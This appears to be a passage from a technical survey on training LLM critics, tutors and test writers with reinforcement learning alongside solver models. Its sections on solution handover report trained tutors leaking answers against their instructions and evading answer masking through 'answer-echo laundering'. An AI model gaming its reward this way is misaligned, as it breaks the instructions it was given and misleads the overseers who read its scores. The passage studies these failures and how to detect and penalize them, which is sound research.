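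The second was to subtract the agent's success rate without a critique instead of the group's average. This version improved early but later fell behind. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time without a critique and, on average, 50% of the time with one. A critique that leads to success 40% of the time then gets an average advantage of +0.2, although it is worse than the critic's average. Subtracting the group's average gives it −0.1. The average gradient is the same with either baseline, as in CTRL, but the signs of the advantages may still matter because the algorithm limits the size of each update.

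The third change paired each continuation with one that had no critique, and used the same random numbers to sample the agent's words in both. The reward was the difference between the two results. The aim was to cancel out luck, but once the two episodes diverge, the same random number may affect a search in one and a final answer in the other. This version improved sooner than the others, but the comparison of all these rewards used only 20 validation tasks and gave no margins of error, so it can't establish which reward is best.

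Branching takes a lot of compute. Every sampled state requires 16 continuations, or 80 when averaging five per critique, and each continuation may involve many model and tool calls. Training on MuSiQue took 2,000 steps before performance leveled off.

The environment must also return to the same state for every branch. With a fixed collection of documents, the training loop can replay the earlier searches. A software task may require saved copies of both files and running programs, and an outside service such as a booking website may not allow a reset. Retroformer and Advisor Models only have to restart a task from the beginning. Caddie is also better suited to tasks that need new information from the environment than to self-contained tasks, where the critic can learn to write out the solution.

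### Learning from a teacher instead

Developers can avoid these costs by training a critic to imitate a stronger model's judgments. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such critic, Agent-RRM. This 8-billion-parameter model reads a completed attempt and writes an analysis, a critique and a score from 0 to 1. It first learned by imitation from 28,000 examples, then by reinforcement learning (GRPO) from 90,000. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied examples of all three outputs. Agent-RRM was trained without measuring whether an agent did better after reading a critique.

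The critiques were still useful. When a frozen Qwen3-8B revised its work after reading them, its score rose from 21.4% to 25.2% on GAIA, a set of questions that require search and other tools, and from 46.7% to 56.7% on the 30 maths problems of AIME24. Fan and colleagues compared these revisions with first attempts but not with unaided second attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

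Agent-RRM helped more when used to train the agent. An agent trained only on whether its answers were correct scored 34.0% on GAIA. Adding Agent-RRM's scores to the reward raised this to 36.9%, and also training the agent on revisions guided by the critiques raised it to 43.7%. After training, the agent worked without a critic.

Judging a finished attempt is different from advising on the next step, so a good evaluator may be a poor advisor. In one of Polezhaev and colleagues' examples, a customer had asked about a camera upgrade but then decided to cancel the order. Agent-RRM's feedback praised the agent's earlier tool calls and its search for a suitable camera, and the agent passed the customer to a human. With Caddie's advice, the agent canceled the order. This isn't a fair test of Agent-RRM, because Fan and colleagues trained it to assess complete attempts.

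In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to comment on a coding agent's work every 5 or 10 steps. The critic first learned from critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, but afterwards only 29% of its own critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Claude's. Most of its other critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had the critic write ten critiques at a time and used a model judge to select the best and worst as further training examples.

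Gandhi and colleagues kept critiques from failed episodes because they thought success depended more on the coding agent than on the critic. The trained critic raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points for six agents. A critic can therefore learn to give useful advice without an outcome reward. Gandhi and colleagues' agents could take up to 150 steps, compared with 12 in Caddie's ALFWorld training, and a single reward at the end would be a much weaker signal over that many steps.

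## When does a critic hand over the solution instead of diagnosing the error?

A critic can also earn its reward through solution handover, which means writing out the answer for the solver to copy. An outcome reward can favor this over explaining the error. Suppose a critic can solve 60% of a set of problems by itself, the solver copies any solution it receives, and a diagnosis alone leads the solver to the right answer 45% of the time. Handover then earns an average reward of 0.60 and diagnosis earns 0.45, so training pushes the critic toward handover.

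The critic can do even better by combining solutions and diagnoses. If it always solves the same 60% of the problems and never the rest, it can give the answers to those it solves and diagnose errors in the others. If diagnosis works equally well on all problems, with an average reward of 0.45, the overall average rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.78.

### What handover requires

A critic hands over the solution only if the task can be solved in one pass from information the critic already has, the critic is good enough to solve it, the critique has room for the solution, and the solver copies it. In the example, suppose the solver copies a fraction f of the solutions and gets 30% of the problems right when it ignores them. Handing over the solution then scores 0.60f + 0.30(1 − f), which exceeds 0.45 only if f is above one half.

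Maths problems can meet all four conditions. Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics on step-by-step maths, and after a few hundred training steps the critics increasingly supplied solutions that the solver could follow directly. They don't measure how common this was, but they explain why the reward favors it.

Take a group of four critiques, each scored by the average result of several revisions. A correct full solution succeeds every time and earns 1, while a wrong full solution earns 0. Two diagnoses leave the solver some work to do and earn 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.36, so the advantages are +1.39, −1.39, +0.28 and −0.28. The correct solution gets five times as strong a push as the better diagnosis, and the critic also learns to avoid wrong solutions. If every critique eventually becomes a full solution that the solver copies, the critic's objective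 turns into

J(θ) = E[R(solution contained in c)]

This is the objective for training a solver. The frozen model only transcribes.

Polezhaev and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which the agent still has to gather information after the critique, because a critic can't write out an answer that depends on a passage nobody has retrieved yet. They caution that tool use alone doesn't rule out handover, and their examples support this. In one question from DeepDive, a set of web-search problems, the agent had to find the exact title of a research paper. Its searches had already turned up the title, and Caddie told it to return that title as the final answer. Telling the agent only that it had enough evidence and should stop searching would have been a diagnosis, but Caddie also chose the answer for it.

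### Instructions and length limits

For question answering, Caddie had instructions not to answer the question, and CTRL's critic had similar instructions not to provide direct solutions. But an outcome reward can reinforce critiques that violate these instructions.

The clearest test comes from tutoring, where a tutor model acts as the critic and a student model as the solver. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor in dialogues about maths problems with a frozen student. Although its prompt prohibited revealing the answer, the tutor leaked the solution in 29.3% of dialogues before training and in 89.5% after training that rewarded only the student's success. The student's solve rate rose by 36.2 percentage points to roughly 60%, close to the 66% that the tutor could solve by itself, as one would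 expect if the student mostly copied.

Length limits don't help much either. The answer to a maths problem is usually shorter than an explanation, so a tight limit can encourage handover. Programs need more space, but CTRL's training limit of 768 tokens per critique is enough for many short programs. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) reduced a tutor's reward when its messages were long, halving any positive reward if every message had 300 tokens. A tutor trained with this reduction, but without a penalty for telling, still handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues.

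### Penalties for leaked answers

A developer can instead penalize handing over the solution. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues set the reward to the share of the student's final answers that were right, then subtracted a penalty λ if any judge model found leaked answers or poor teaching style in the dialogue. The table shows the results on 500 new problems, with a different model judging leakage.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
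|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The smallest penalty removed most of the leakage and lowered student success by about 5 points. Reducing leakage to 5.4% lowered success by 15 points. The trade-off is uneven, since λ = 1.25 did better than λ = 1.0 on both measures, which suggests that chance differences between runs amount to several points.

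The penalty needed to discourage handover depends on how likely the critic is to solve the problem. In the opening example, a penalty above 0.15 gives diagnosis the higher average reward. But on a problem that the critic is sure to solve, handover earns 1 and diagnosis earns 0.45, so the penalty has to exceed 0.55. If the judge detects only half of the handovers, the penalty has to exceed 1.10.

Judges and people both miss handovers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one dialogue, from the tutor with λ = 0.75, as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9, so the number entered was 81 and the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor wrongly told the student that the answer should have been 81, claimed that it was not giving the answer away, and then asked for the answer. The student replied "81", and the tutor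 praised it for working this out alone. In the example of bad tutoring on the same problem, another model solved everything for the student and got 6,561.

Leakage rates also depend heavily on how leakage is defined. Macina and colleagues count a tutor as leaking the solution if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, or asks a question that already contains the key step. They found leakage in 83% of dialogues with a tutor from the earlier project and in 93% with the untrained model it started from. Their dialogues and prompts also differed from the earlier project's, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but leakage rates from different papers can't be compared.

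### Hiding the answer

Another remedy is to remove the answer before the solver can use it. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) proposes a filter that controls what a tutor may release to a learner. It covers final answers, decisive calculations and hints so narrow that the learner no longer has to work out the key step. It needs this breadth because a filter that only deleted the number 81 would let "nine squared" through. If a developer trained a critic behind such a filter, the reward would favor any wording that got the answer past it. A strict filter may also delete a value that a diagnosis needs, such as the output that exposes a bug.

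Macina and colleagues kept the dialogue the same but changed the test that follows it. The student has to solve a new version of the problem, and it sees the old dialogue with every tutor message replaced by "(hidden)". For example, a student tutored on finding the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 might be tested on 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so being told "53" doesn't help, and the student can use only the reasoning it wrote down during the dialogue.

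This removed the benefit of handing over the solution, but the tutor still did it. The tutor that handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues had trained with this test. Its students improved by 0.23 of the possible gain, compared with 0.25 for a tutor that was also checked for handover and for factual errors. Failing either check earned a reward of −0.2, and with the checks handover fell to 31%. Macina and colleagues conclude that a behavior that isn't penalized "is not unlearned". Testing the student on a new problem also reduced handover, which was 47% when they kept the masking and the checks but used the original problem.

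During development, some tutors also got around the masking by telling the student the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put the answer into messages that the mask left visible. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering", and their judge now rejects dictated replies. Handover still occurred with the finished recipe, at a rate of 31% for a 4-billion-parameter tutor and 9% for a 27-billion-parameter one. The larger tutor's rate was also 9% before training. The comparisons that left out the checks or the new problem were single runs at the smallest size.

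To train a critic, a developer could show the solver the critique and then score the solver on a variant of the original problem that invites the same mistake. The critique can't be hidden, because the solver would have nothing to revise from. An answer copied from the critique would earn nothing on the variant, while a diagnosis might still help. However, a critique that dictated the whole method would still pass, and the score would no longer measure whether the solver fixed its original answer.

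### Critics too weak to solve the task

A critic that can't solve the task has no correct solution to hand over. Gandhi and colleagues designed their 4- and 8-billion-parameter coding critics around this limit. The critic checks the agent's work for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misreading the problem, then gives a sentence or two of general guidance. Its instructions forbid code, commands and suggestions about where in the code to look. Gandhi and colleagues call such specific help "backseat driving" and argue that it would replace a larger agent's reasoning with a small critic's weaker instructions.

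They tested this by comparing high-level critiques with detailed ones that could include code. The table shows the share of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that each of two agents solved. Claude Opus 4.6 was the teacher model for the small critics.

| Critic | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high-level | 26.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, detailed | 40.6% | 48.0% |
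| Trained 8B critic, high-level | 13.8% | 25.2% |
| Trained 8B critic, detailed | 12.6% | 24.6% |

With Opus, the agent solved 32 of 50 sampled issues when given detailed critiques and 22 when given high-level ones, and copying seems to be the main reason for the difference. On average, 32% of the lines in the agent's final code came directly from the detailed critiques, compared with 1% from the high-level ones. The detailed critiques averaged fewer than seven lines, so only a very tight length limit could have prevented this.

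With the small critics, high-level critiques were ahead by only six issues for one agent and three for the other. These margins are too small to show that detail hurts, but the large advantage of detailed critiques disappeared, as one would expect if that advantage depended on the critic's ability to write correct code.

Choosing a weak critic doesn't reliably prevent it from handing over solutions. A critic that solves fewer problems than the solver overall may still solve some that the solver can't, and the outcome reward encourages it to hand over those answers. Weak critics also tend to write worse diagnoses. Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues gave critics of three sizes the test results and had them advise a 32-billion-parameter solver. The solver's success rate didn't change with a 7-billion-parameter critic, but rose by a relative 30% with a 14-billion-parameter critic and 50%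 with one of its own size. Gandhi and colleagues trained their critic on high-level critiques, but in one case it went beyond general guidance and named a specific file and line as the key issue.

### How to detect handover

For problems with short answers, a developer can search each critique for the final answer. This search misses answers written in an equivalent form and wrongly flags critiques that only confirm a correct first answer. For code, Gandhi and colleagues measure the share of lines in the final program that also appear in the critique. This measure misses solutions spelled out in prose and may count common lines that the solver would have written anyway.

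Wrong answers provide stronger evidence of copying. If a revision repeats an unusual mistake from a solution in the critique, the solver probably copied it. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' examples, Opus suggested two designs for a fix. The agent chose the wrong one and wrote 46 lines around a new class that the official fix doesn't contain. Most of the submitted lines came from the critique.

To test whether a critic's gains come from handing over solutions, a developer can delete the answer or code from a set of critiques, leave the explanations in place and run the solver again. If most of the gain disappears, it depended on the deleted solutions. Having the solver revise its work several times from the same critique takes less work and can provide a warning sign. If a diagnosis leads to success 60% of the time, five revisions will all succeed or all fail only about 9% of the time. If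 the solver copies a full solution, the five results will nearly always match. Developers should therefore read the critiques when the share of unanimous results grows during training, although a very clear diagnosis of a simple bug can also produce unanimous results.

CTRL's similarity scores can't show whether its critic hands over solutions. Xie and colleagues compared the text of the solver's first program with that of its revision, after standardizing variable names. Average similarity was lower with CTRL (0.313) than with the untrained critic (0.482), which reflects larger rewrites. But the comparison leaves out the critique, so it can't show whether the critic or the solver designed the new program. A large rewrite may follow from a dictated solution, a suggestion to use another algorithm, or a simple request to start again, which the hints in CTRL's first training stage had encouraged.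 Similarity also stays high when a critique supplies the one corrected line that a program needs, even though the critic has handed over the solution.

Their sample critiques contain no finished code, but one comes close to handing over the solution. In the problem, numbers are arranged in a circle, and the solver is told whether each neighboring pair is equal and must decide whether this information is consistent. The critique names a suitable data structure and explains how to process both kinds of pair and what to check at the end. A measure of copied lines would not flag this critique, but a judge could reasonably say that the solver only had to translate the plan into Python.

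CTRL's success rate is some evidence that its critic does more than hand over solutions. The critic started as a copy of the solver, so if it had only written out programs the solver could already produce, success on CodeContests should have stayed near 7.88% instead of rising to 11.76%. But training may have made the critic a better solver, able to hand over programs that the original model couldn't write. Testing the trained critic on the problems directly would help to settle this, and so would comparing its critiques with the revised programs.

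### Is handover a fault if only the answer matters?

A user who wants working software may not care which model wrote it. By that standard, telling Opus not to give code hurt the results. Qwen3-32B's solve rate fell by 13.8 percentage points, while the cost per issue fell by only 7 cents, from 34 to 27. Human reviewers also suggest exact changes when that is the quickest way to fix a bug. And if only the solver has access to the necessary files or tools, it is reasonable to have it carry out a stronger model's solution.

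But if the critic does all the solving, the fair comparison is with the critic working alone. The solver's first attempt and its revision use more compute and add another chance of error. Copying also removes an independent check. Suppose the critic is wrong on 40% of problems, and the solver would have got 30% of those right. A solver that always copies gets these wrong too, losing 12% of all problems. Handover may still produce more correct answers overall, as in the opening example, but a solver that could recognize bad solutions would do better.

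Polezhaev and colleagues object that a critic trained this way becomes a task solver, which limits its use with other models and tasks. Any solver that follows feedback can copy an answer, but a solver that already gets those problems right gains nothing. A diagnosis can help even when the critic couldn't have finished the task itself. Handing over solutions is therefore acceptable in a system that only has to produce answers, but the success rate is then poor evidence that the critic has learned to critique. Developers who claim it has should also report how many of the problems the critic solves alone.

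## What changes when the critic and the solver learn together?

A critic that doesn't change can become less useful as the solver learns. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the household simulation ALFWorld, in which an agent tried to cool an apple in the sink and the critic advised using the fridge. This advice helps until the agent has learned it. After that, the agent's remaining failures have other causes, and a critic that has only seen the old failures may give little useful feedback on them.

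### Evidence that feedback goes stale

Polezhaev and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained the solver on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, then paired it with the critics they had trained for the original solver and with a new critic trained for the improved one.

| Setting | Solver | No critic | Original critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied passages | Original | 21.56% | 46.88% | – |
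| Supplied passages | Trained | 49.69% | 51.69% | 63.56% |
| Wikipedia search | Original | 10.38% | 21.13% | – |
| Wikipedia search | Trained | 19.69% | 24.44% | 23.38% |

With supplied passages, the original critic added 25.3 points to the untrained solver's score but only 2.0 to the trained solver's. The new critic added 13.88 points to the trained solver's score. The original critic had brought the untrained solver to 46.88%, close to the 49.69% the solver reached through its own training. Perhaps the original critic and the training taught the same search habits, which would make that critic's advice redundant for the trained solver.

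With Wikipedia search, the order reversed, with the original critic adding 4.75 points and the new one 3.69. This is weak evidence against staleness. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a separate original critic for each setting, but they trained the new critic only with supplied passages, not with Wikipedia search. The difference of about one point is also smaller than the standard error of either gain.

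A solver can also get worse at acting on advice. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) paired one critic with two versions of Llama-3-8B on three tasks, WebShop (a simulated shop), ScienceWorld (a science simulation) and TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items). The critic raised the untrained solver's average score from 12.65 to 61.44. It raised the score of a version fine-tuned on expert demonstrations by much less, from 51.66 to 62.21.

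On ScienceWorld, fine-tuning the solver raised its score from 14.48 to 32.85 when it worked alone, but lowered its score with the critic from 68.51 to 55.94. A better solver leaves the critic less to fix, which could explain a smaller gain from the critic but not a lower final score. Either fine-tuning made the solver less responsive to advice, or the advice no longer suited what it was doing.

*No More Stale Feedback* tracks how an agent and its critic change when its method, ECHO, trains them together. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed the agent's failures from early, middle and late in training, and the main causes changed over time. On WebShop, the share of critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The agent corrected the problem the critique raised in 75% of cases early on and in 95% later. The critic's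 training may have made its feedback more precise, so these figures don't show how well a fixed critic would have done.

Training data can become outdated in the same way. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues point out that critiques of planted errors or of a model's earlier answers don't match what the model writes now. They therefore train reasoning and critique together on the model's current output.

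### Training the solver to follow a fixed critic

Yang and colleagues train the critic first, then keep it fixed while they train the solver to use its feedback, a method they call critique-guided improvement. The critic learns to imitate critiques by GPT-4, which had an expert's solution for reference. At each step of a task, the solver proposes several actions, the critic comments on each, and the solver then decides what to do.

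Only successful episodes become training data for the solver. It learns to imitate the actions in these episodes and to produce each action after reading the critiques that preceded it. The data also include expert demonstrations and ordinary conversations. Yang and colleagues repeat this for three rounds, collecting new episodes with the latest solver but fine-tuning the original model each time.

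After three rounds, the solver scored 74.20 with the critic's help, compared with 62.21 for the solver fine-tuned only on demonstrations and 58.21 after three rounds of a similar procedure without a critic. The examples of following critiques mattered most. When Yang and colleagues left them out of the first round, the average fell from 68.50 to 50.37, below the untrained solver's 61.44 with the same critic. Training the solver on the tasks without practice in using critiques apparently made the critiques less effective.

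Yang and colleagues report taking 350 training tasks from ScienceWorld's test set, so the ScienceWorld scores may partly reflect tasks the models had already seen. Because the critic stays fixed throughout, the experiment can't show whether updating it would have helped more.

### Taking turns

Kim and colleagues update both models, but one at a time. Each of their three rounds works as follows:

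1. The solver stays fixed while the critic writes four critiques of each draft. The solver revises the draft once with each critique, and GRPO trains the critic on TAISCORE, the judge's score for the critique and revision together. This step uses 2,000 prompts.
2. The critic stays fixed while the solver drafts and revises answers to 3,000 other prompts. A judge that can't see the critiques compares each revision with its draft, and Kim and colleagues sample 2,000 pairs in which it preferred the revision.
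3. The solver trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the revision more likely relative to the draft.

For a prompt x, draft y₀ and revision y₁, DPO measures how far the solver π has moved from a frozen copy of itself, π_ref:

Δ = log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − log [π(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x)]

Training minimizes −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is 0.1. This loss falls as Δ rises. The critique doesn't appear in the formula, so the solver learns to write on its first try what it previously wrote only after feedback.

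Training the solver on revisions guided by a fixed TAISCORE critic raised the WritingBench score of its first drafts from 72.33 to 75.96, and training the critic and solver in turns raised it to 76.72. The 0.76-point difference is larger than the variation between repeated sets of answers, which had a standard deviation of about 0.14. But those sets came from the same trained models, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. Human judgments showed a clearer difference. A majority of three people preferred the solver trained in turns with the critic on 36 of 50 prompts, and the solver trained with the fixed critic on 5.

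The updated critic may not explain all of the improvement. Both solvers trained on 6,000 pairs, but the fixed-critic solver used revisions of its original drafts in a single stage. The other solver trained in three stages, and the later pairs came from its improved drafts. Using newer drafts could have helped even with the same critic. Repeating the three solver updates with the first round's critic would separate the two effects.

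### Updating both models in the same step

ECHO updates both models after every batch of attempts. The solver first attempts a task and receives a score s₀ between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the solver tries again with each one. GRPO then trains the solver on the new scores and the critic on a reward computed from the old and new scores. For a new score s₁, the critic's reward is

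ln [(1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁)]

The critic earns a reward of about 0.05 when the score rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 when it rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The larger reward is meant to keep the critic looking for small faults in work that is already good. But GRPO cancels much of this effect because it rescales the rewards of all eight critiques, which concern the same first attempt.

The logarithm's remaining effect is to favor near-perfect results. A critique that always leads to a score of 0.75 earns less reward than one that leads to 0.5 half the time and 1 the other half, although the average score is the same. The logarithm makes no difference on tasks scored only as pass or fail. WebShop and ScienceWorld both give partial credit, and replacing the logarithm with the plain difference in scores lowered Qwen3-4B's result from 90.03 to 86.69 on WebShop and from 82.88 to 78.55 on ScienceWorld.

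The table compares ECHO with ordinary GRPO training of the solver and with a version of ECHO whose critic stays fixed. The solver is Qwen3-4B, and DeepSearch is a set of questions that require several searches.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| With a fixed critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
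| With a learning critic | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

The learning critic beat the fixed one by 8.3 points on average, and by 6.0 points when the solver was Qwen2.5-7B. On ScienceWorld, both solvers did worse with the fixed critic than with no critic, by 10.6 and 9.1 points. *No More Stale Feedback* suggests that the solver followed irrelevant advice, which led to longer chains of errors.

But this experiment doesn't isolate staleness. By default, ECHO's critic starts as the same base model as the solver, so keeping it fixed from the start means comparing a trained critic with an untrained one. A better test would use a critic trained on early attempts and then frozen. The WebShop training curve does fit the staleness account, since the version with the fixed critic did well early and slowed down later. Polezhaev and colleagues' experiment is still the stronger evidence, because they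 had trained both critics.

ECHO's extra cost was moderate. Training took between 11% and 25% longer than ordinary GRPO, mostly because second attempts have longer prompts.

### One model in both roles

ICRL uses a single model as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The model attempts a task, and if it fails, it writes a critique and starts the task again with the critique in its prompt. The solver's reward is the task score. The critique's reward is 1 if the next attempt succeeds and the change in task score otherwise. Each training step updates the model's parameters using both attempts and critiques.

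The aim is for the solver to succeed without the critique, which creates a problem. If the solver trains on second attempts with the critique still in the prompt, it may only learn to succeed when it has advice. If Lin and colleagues simply delete the critique, they train the solver on actions it would not have chosen by itself. They therefore delete it but weight each token in the second attempt by

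w = π(token | task, text so far) / π(token | task, critique, text so far)

with a maximum of 2. Suppose the critique about cooling the apple raises the probability of going to the fridge from 3% to 60%. The weight is then 0.05, so this choice has little influence on the update. A token that is equally likely with and without the critique has a weight of 1.

This is importance weighting. Apart from the cap, averaging with these weights over tokens chosen with the critique gives the same result as averaging over tokens chosen without it. The correction applies to one token at a time, but the earlier actions still come from an attempt that had advice, so the solver practices in situations it might rarely reach alone, such as standing at the fridge with the apple. But the choices it most needs to learn get the smallest weights. The average weight rose during training, as one would expect if the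 solver was gradually absorbing the advice.

The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B on first attempts without a critique. Critique-GRPO also uses critiques to train the solver but doesn't train the critic.

| Training | Agent tasks | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.8 | 75.3 |

ICRL scored 1.2 points higher than Critique-GRPO on agent tasks and 2.0 points higher on maths. The two methods differ in other ways too, so not all of this gain is due to the learning critic. Removing the token weights had about as large an effect, lowering ICRL's overall average from 69.8 to 67.8.

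### Instability and credit

When two models learn from each other, each can hold the other back. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied a policy rewarded by the scores of a reward model that is also still learning. The policy gets noisy rewards while the reward model is poor, and the reward model has little to learn from until the policy improves.

The three methods that train a critic here avoid the worst of this because the score comes from outside the critic and solver. ECHO and ICRL use the task's own scoring, and Kim and colleagues use a fixed judge. But if the outside score rewards the wrong thing, the critic can learn to recommend it and the solver can learn to do it.

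*ExecuCritic* (2026) deals with a scoring critic that learns alongside a programming model. It combines two advantages for each program, A from running the code and S from the critic's scores:

advantage = A + αρS

Here α is a fixed weight and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the execution results within the group. If the critic's ranking of the programs matches the test results, ρ is near 1 and the critic's scores count. If the rankings are unrelated, ρ is near 0 and the scores have almost no effect. This weighting protects the programming model from a critic that is not yet reliable, but it requires execution results that differ within the group.

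In ICRL, the critic also gets less training data as the solver improves, because it writes critiques only after failures. The solver attempts each task eight times, and GRPO needs at least two critiques to compare. If failures were spread evenly across tasks, a solver that succeeds 40% of the time would fail at least twice on 99% of tasks. At a 90% success rate, it would do so on only 19%. In practice, failures cluster on hard tasks, so the critic would keep learning from those.

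Giving credit to the right model is even harder. In ICRL's ALFWorld training, the critic's average reward rose from about 26% to 60% while the solver's success rate rose from about 40% to over 90%. A better solver would have succeeded more often even with the old critiques, so the critic's higher reward doesn't by itself show that its advice improved.

Lin and colleagues calculate advantages separately for the two roles, and removing this separation lowered the overall average from 69.8 to 68.4. Without it, a critique could get a negative advantage only because solvers' attempts usually earn more than critiques. *JoMoHa* (2026) takes a related approach to training a solver together with an "Engineer", a model that designs the setup in which the solver works. Each model has its own value function, which also receives information such as the current training version. This helps the value functions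 account for a changing partner when predicting rewards, but it doesn't show which model caused an improvement.

A developer can get a clearer answer by saving both models before and after joint training and testing all four critic-solver pairs. If the new critic helps the old solver no more than the old critic did, but helps the new solver much more, it has adapted to that solver rather than become better in general. Polezhaev and colleagues don't report results for the original solver with the new critic, so we can't tell whether their critic adapted to its solver or improved in general.

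Lin and colleagues kept the trained ICRL solver fixed and swapped the critic. The solver's success rate on ALFWorld was 90.5% without a critic, 95.0% with its own critic, 95.0% with an untrained 20-billion-parameter model and 94.5% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter one. On WebShop, its own critic raised success from 76.0% to 78.5%, slightly less than the two larger models did. Testing the original 8-billion-parameter model as critic would show how much the training improved the feedback, but that comparison is missing.

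### Does the solver still need a critic?

A solver can absorb much of a critic's advice. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the untrained solver scored 75.11 on WritingBench when it revised its drafts with the fixed TAISCORE critic. After training on revisions made with that critic's help, it scored 75.96 on first drafts, so for this task it no longer needed the critic to reach the same quality. The judge may also have contributed, since the solver trained only on revisions the judge preferred.

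ICRL's solver still improved with a critic, by 4.5 points on ALFWorld and 2.5 on WebShop, but the critic's advice accounts for only part of these gains. The critic responds only to failures, which gives the solver a second attempt, and some of those attempts would have succeeded without advice. The main advantage of ICRL's own critic over the two larger ones was brevity. Its critiques on ALFWorld averaged 57 tokens, compared with 527 and 922 for the others.

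The strongest reason to keep a critic is that a new one still helped the MuSiQue solver after the solver's own training had leveled off. The solver might also learn from the critic's advice, but Polezhaev and colleagues leave joint training to future work, so it's unknown whether the solver could reach 63.56% without a critic.

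## How do code writers, test writers and verifiers train each other?

A critic's advice is hard to check by itself, but a computer can run a unit test, which consists of an input for a program and the expected output. If the program returns something else, the solver learns that the program fails on that input, but not why. A verifier gives a verdict or a score and, unlike the jointly trained critics in the previous section, doesn't have to give advice. Developers can use tests and verifiers to choose among several attempts or to reward a solver during training. Both can be wrong, so training a test writer or a verifier requires a way to score what it produces.

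### One table of programs and tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write both programs and tests. In its method, CURE, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. CURE then runs every program on every one of these tests and on trusted tests that come with the problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests.

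Suppose the task is to find the largest product of two numbers in a list. Programs A and B are correct. Program C multiplies the two largest numbers, which fails when two negative numbers have a larger product. Program D multiplies the two numbers farthest from zero, which fails when they have opposite signs. The table shows five generated tests, and the last two have wrong expected outputs.

| Input | Expected output | A and B | C | D | Reward for the test |
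|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| −5, −4, 1, 2 | 20 | pass | fail | pass | 1 |
| −6, −5, 1, 7 | 30 | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| −5, −4, 1, 2 | 2 | fail | pass | fail | −1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

The first test is correct but useless for choosing a program, because every program passes it and the ranking stays the same. Tests like this are also the easiest to get right, so if the model got as much reward for them as for the third test, it could collect the full reward by writing only easy tests. The fourth test is harmful because it moves C ahead of A and B.

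### From ranking to a reward

CURE's test reward comes from the way developers use the tests, which is to choose the program that passes the most of them. Take one right and one wrong program. A test adds +1 to the right program's lead if only the right program passes, −1 if only the wrong one does, and 0 otherwise. Let u be the share of tests that are correct, a the chance that the wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes an incorrect one. A right program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one, so the average change in its lead is

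μ = u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b

If μ is positive, the right program almost certainly scores higher than a wrong one when there are enough tests. Wang and colleagues prove that with m independent tests, the probability of this is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8).

To reward a single test, they estimate μ from the table. Let v be 1 if every right program passes the test and 0 otherwise, and let f be the share of wrong programs that pass it. Using v for u, and f for both a and b, gives

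v(1 − f) − (1 − v)f = v − f

Multiplying by the number of wrong programs, W, which is the same for every test of a problem, gives the reward Wv − w, where w is the number of wrong programs that pass. A test that every right program passes therefore earns one point for each wrong program it exposes. Any other test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it. (The printed formula for v multiplies over all programs, which would make v zero whenever any program is wrong, but the accompanying explanation counts only the right ones.)

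The training algorithm then compares each reward with the average for the same problem. The average in the table is 0.4, so the easy first test is slightly discouraged. If most of the tests were harmful, the average would be negative and the easy test would be encouraged, which is reasonable early in training because an easy test does no harm. The formula doesn't work when none of the programs is right, because tests that every program fails then get the highest reward, even if their expected outputs are wrong. Problems with no correct program therefore shouldn't be used to train the test writer.

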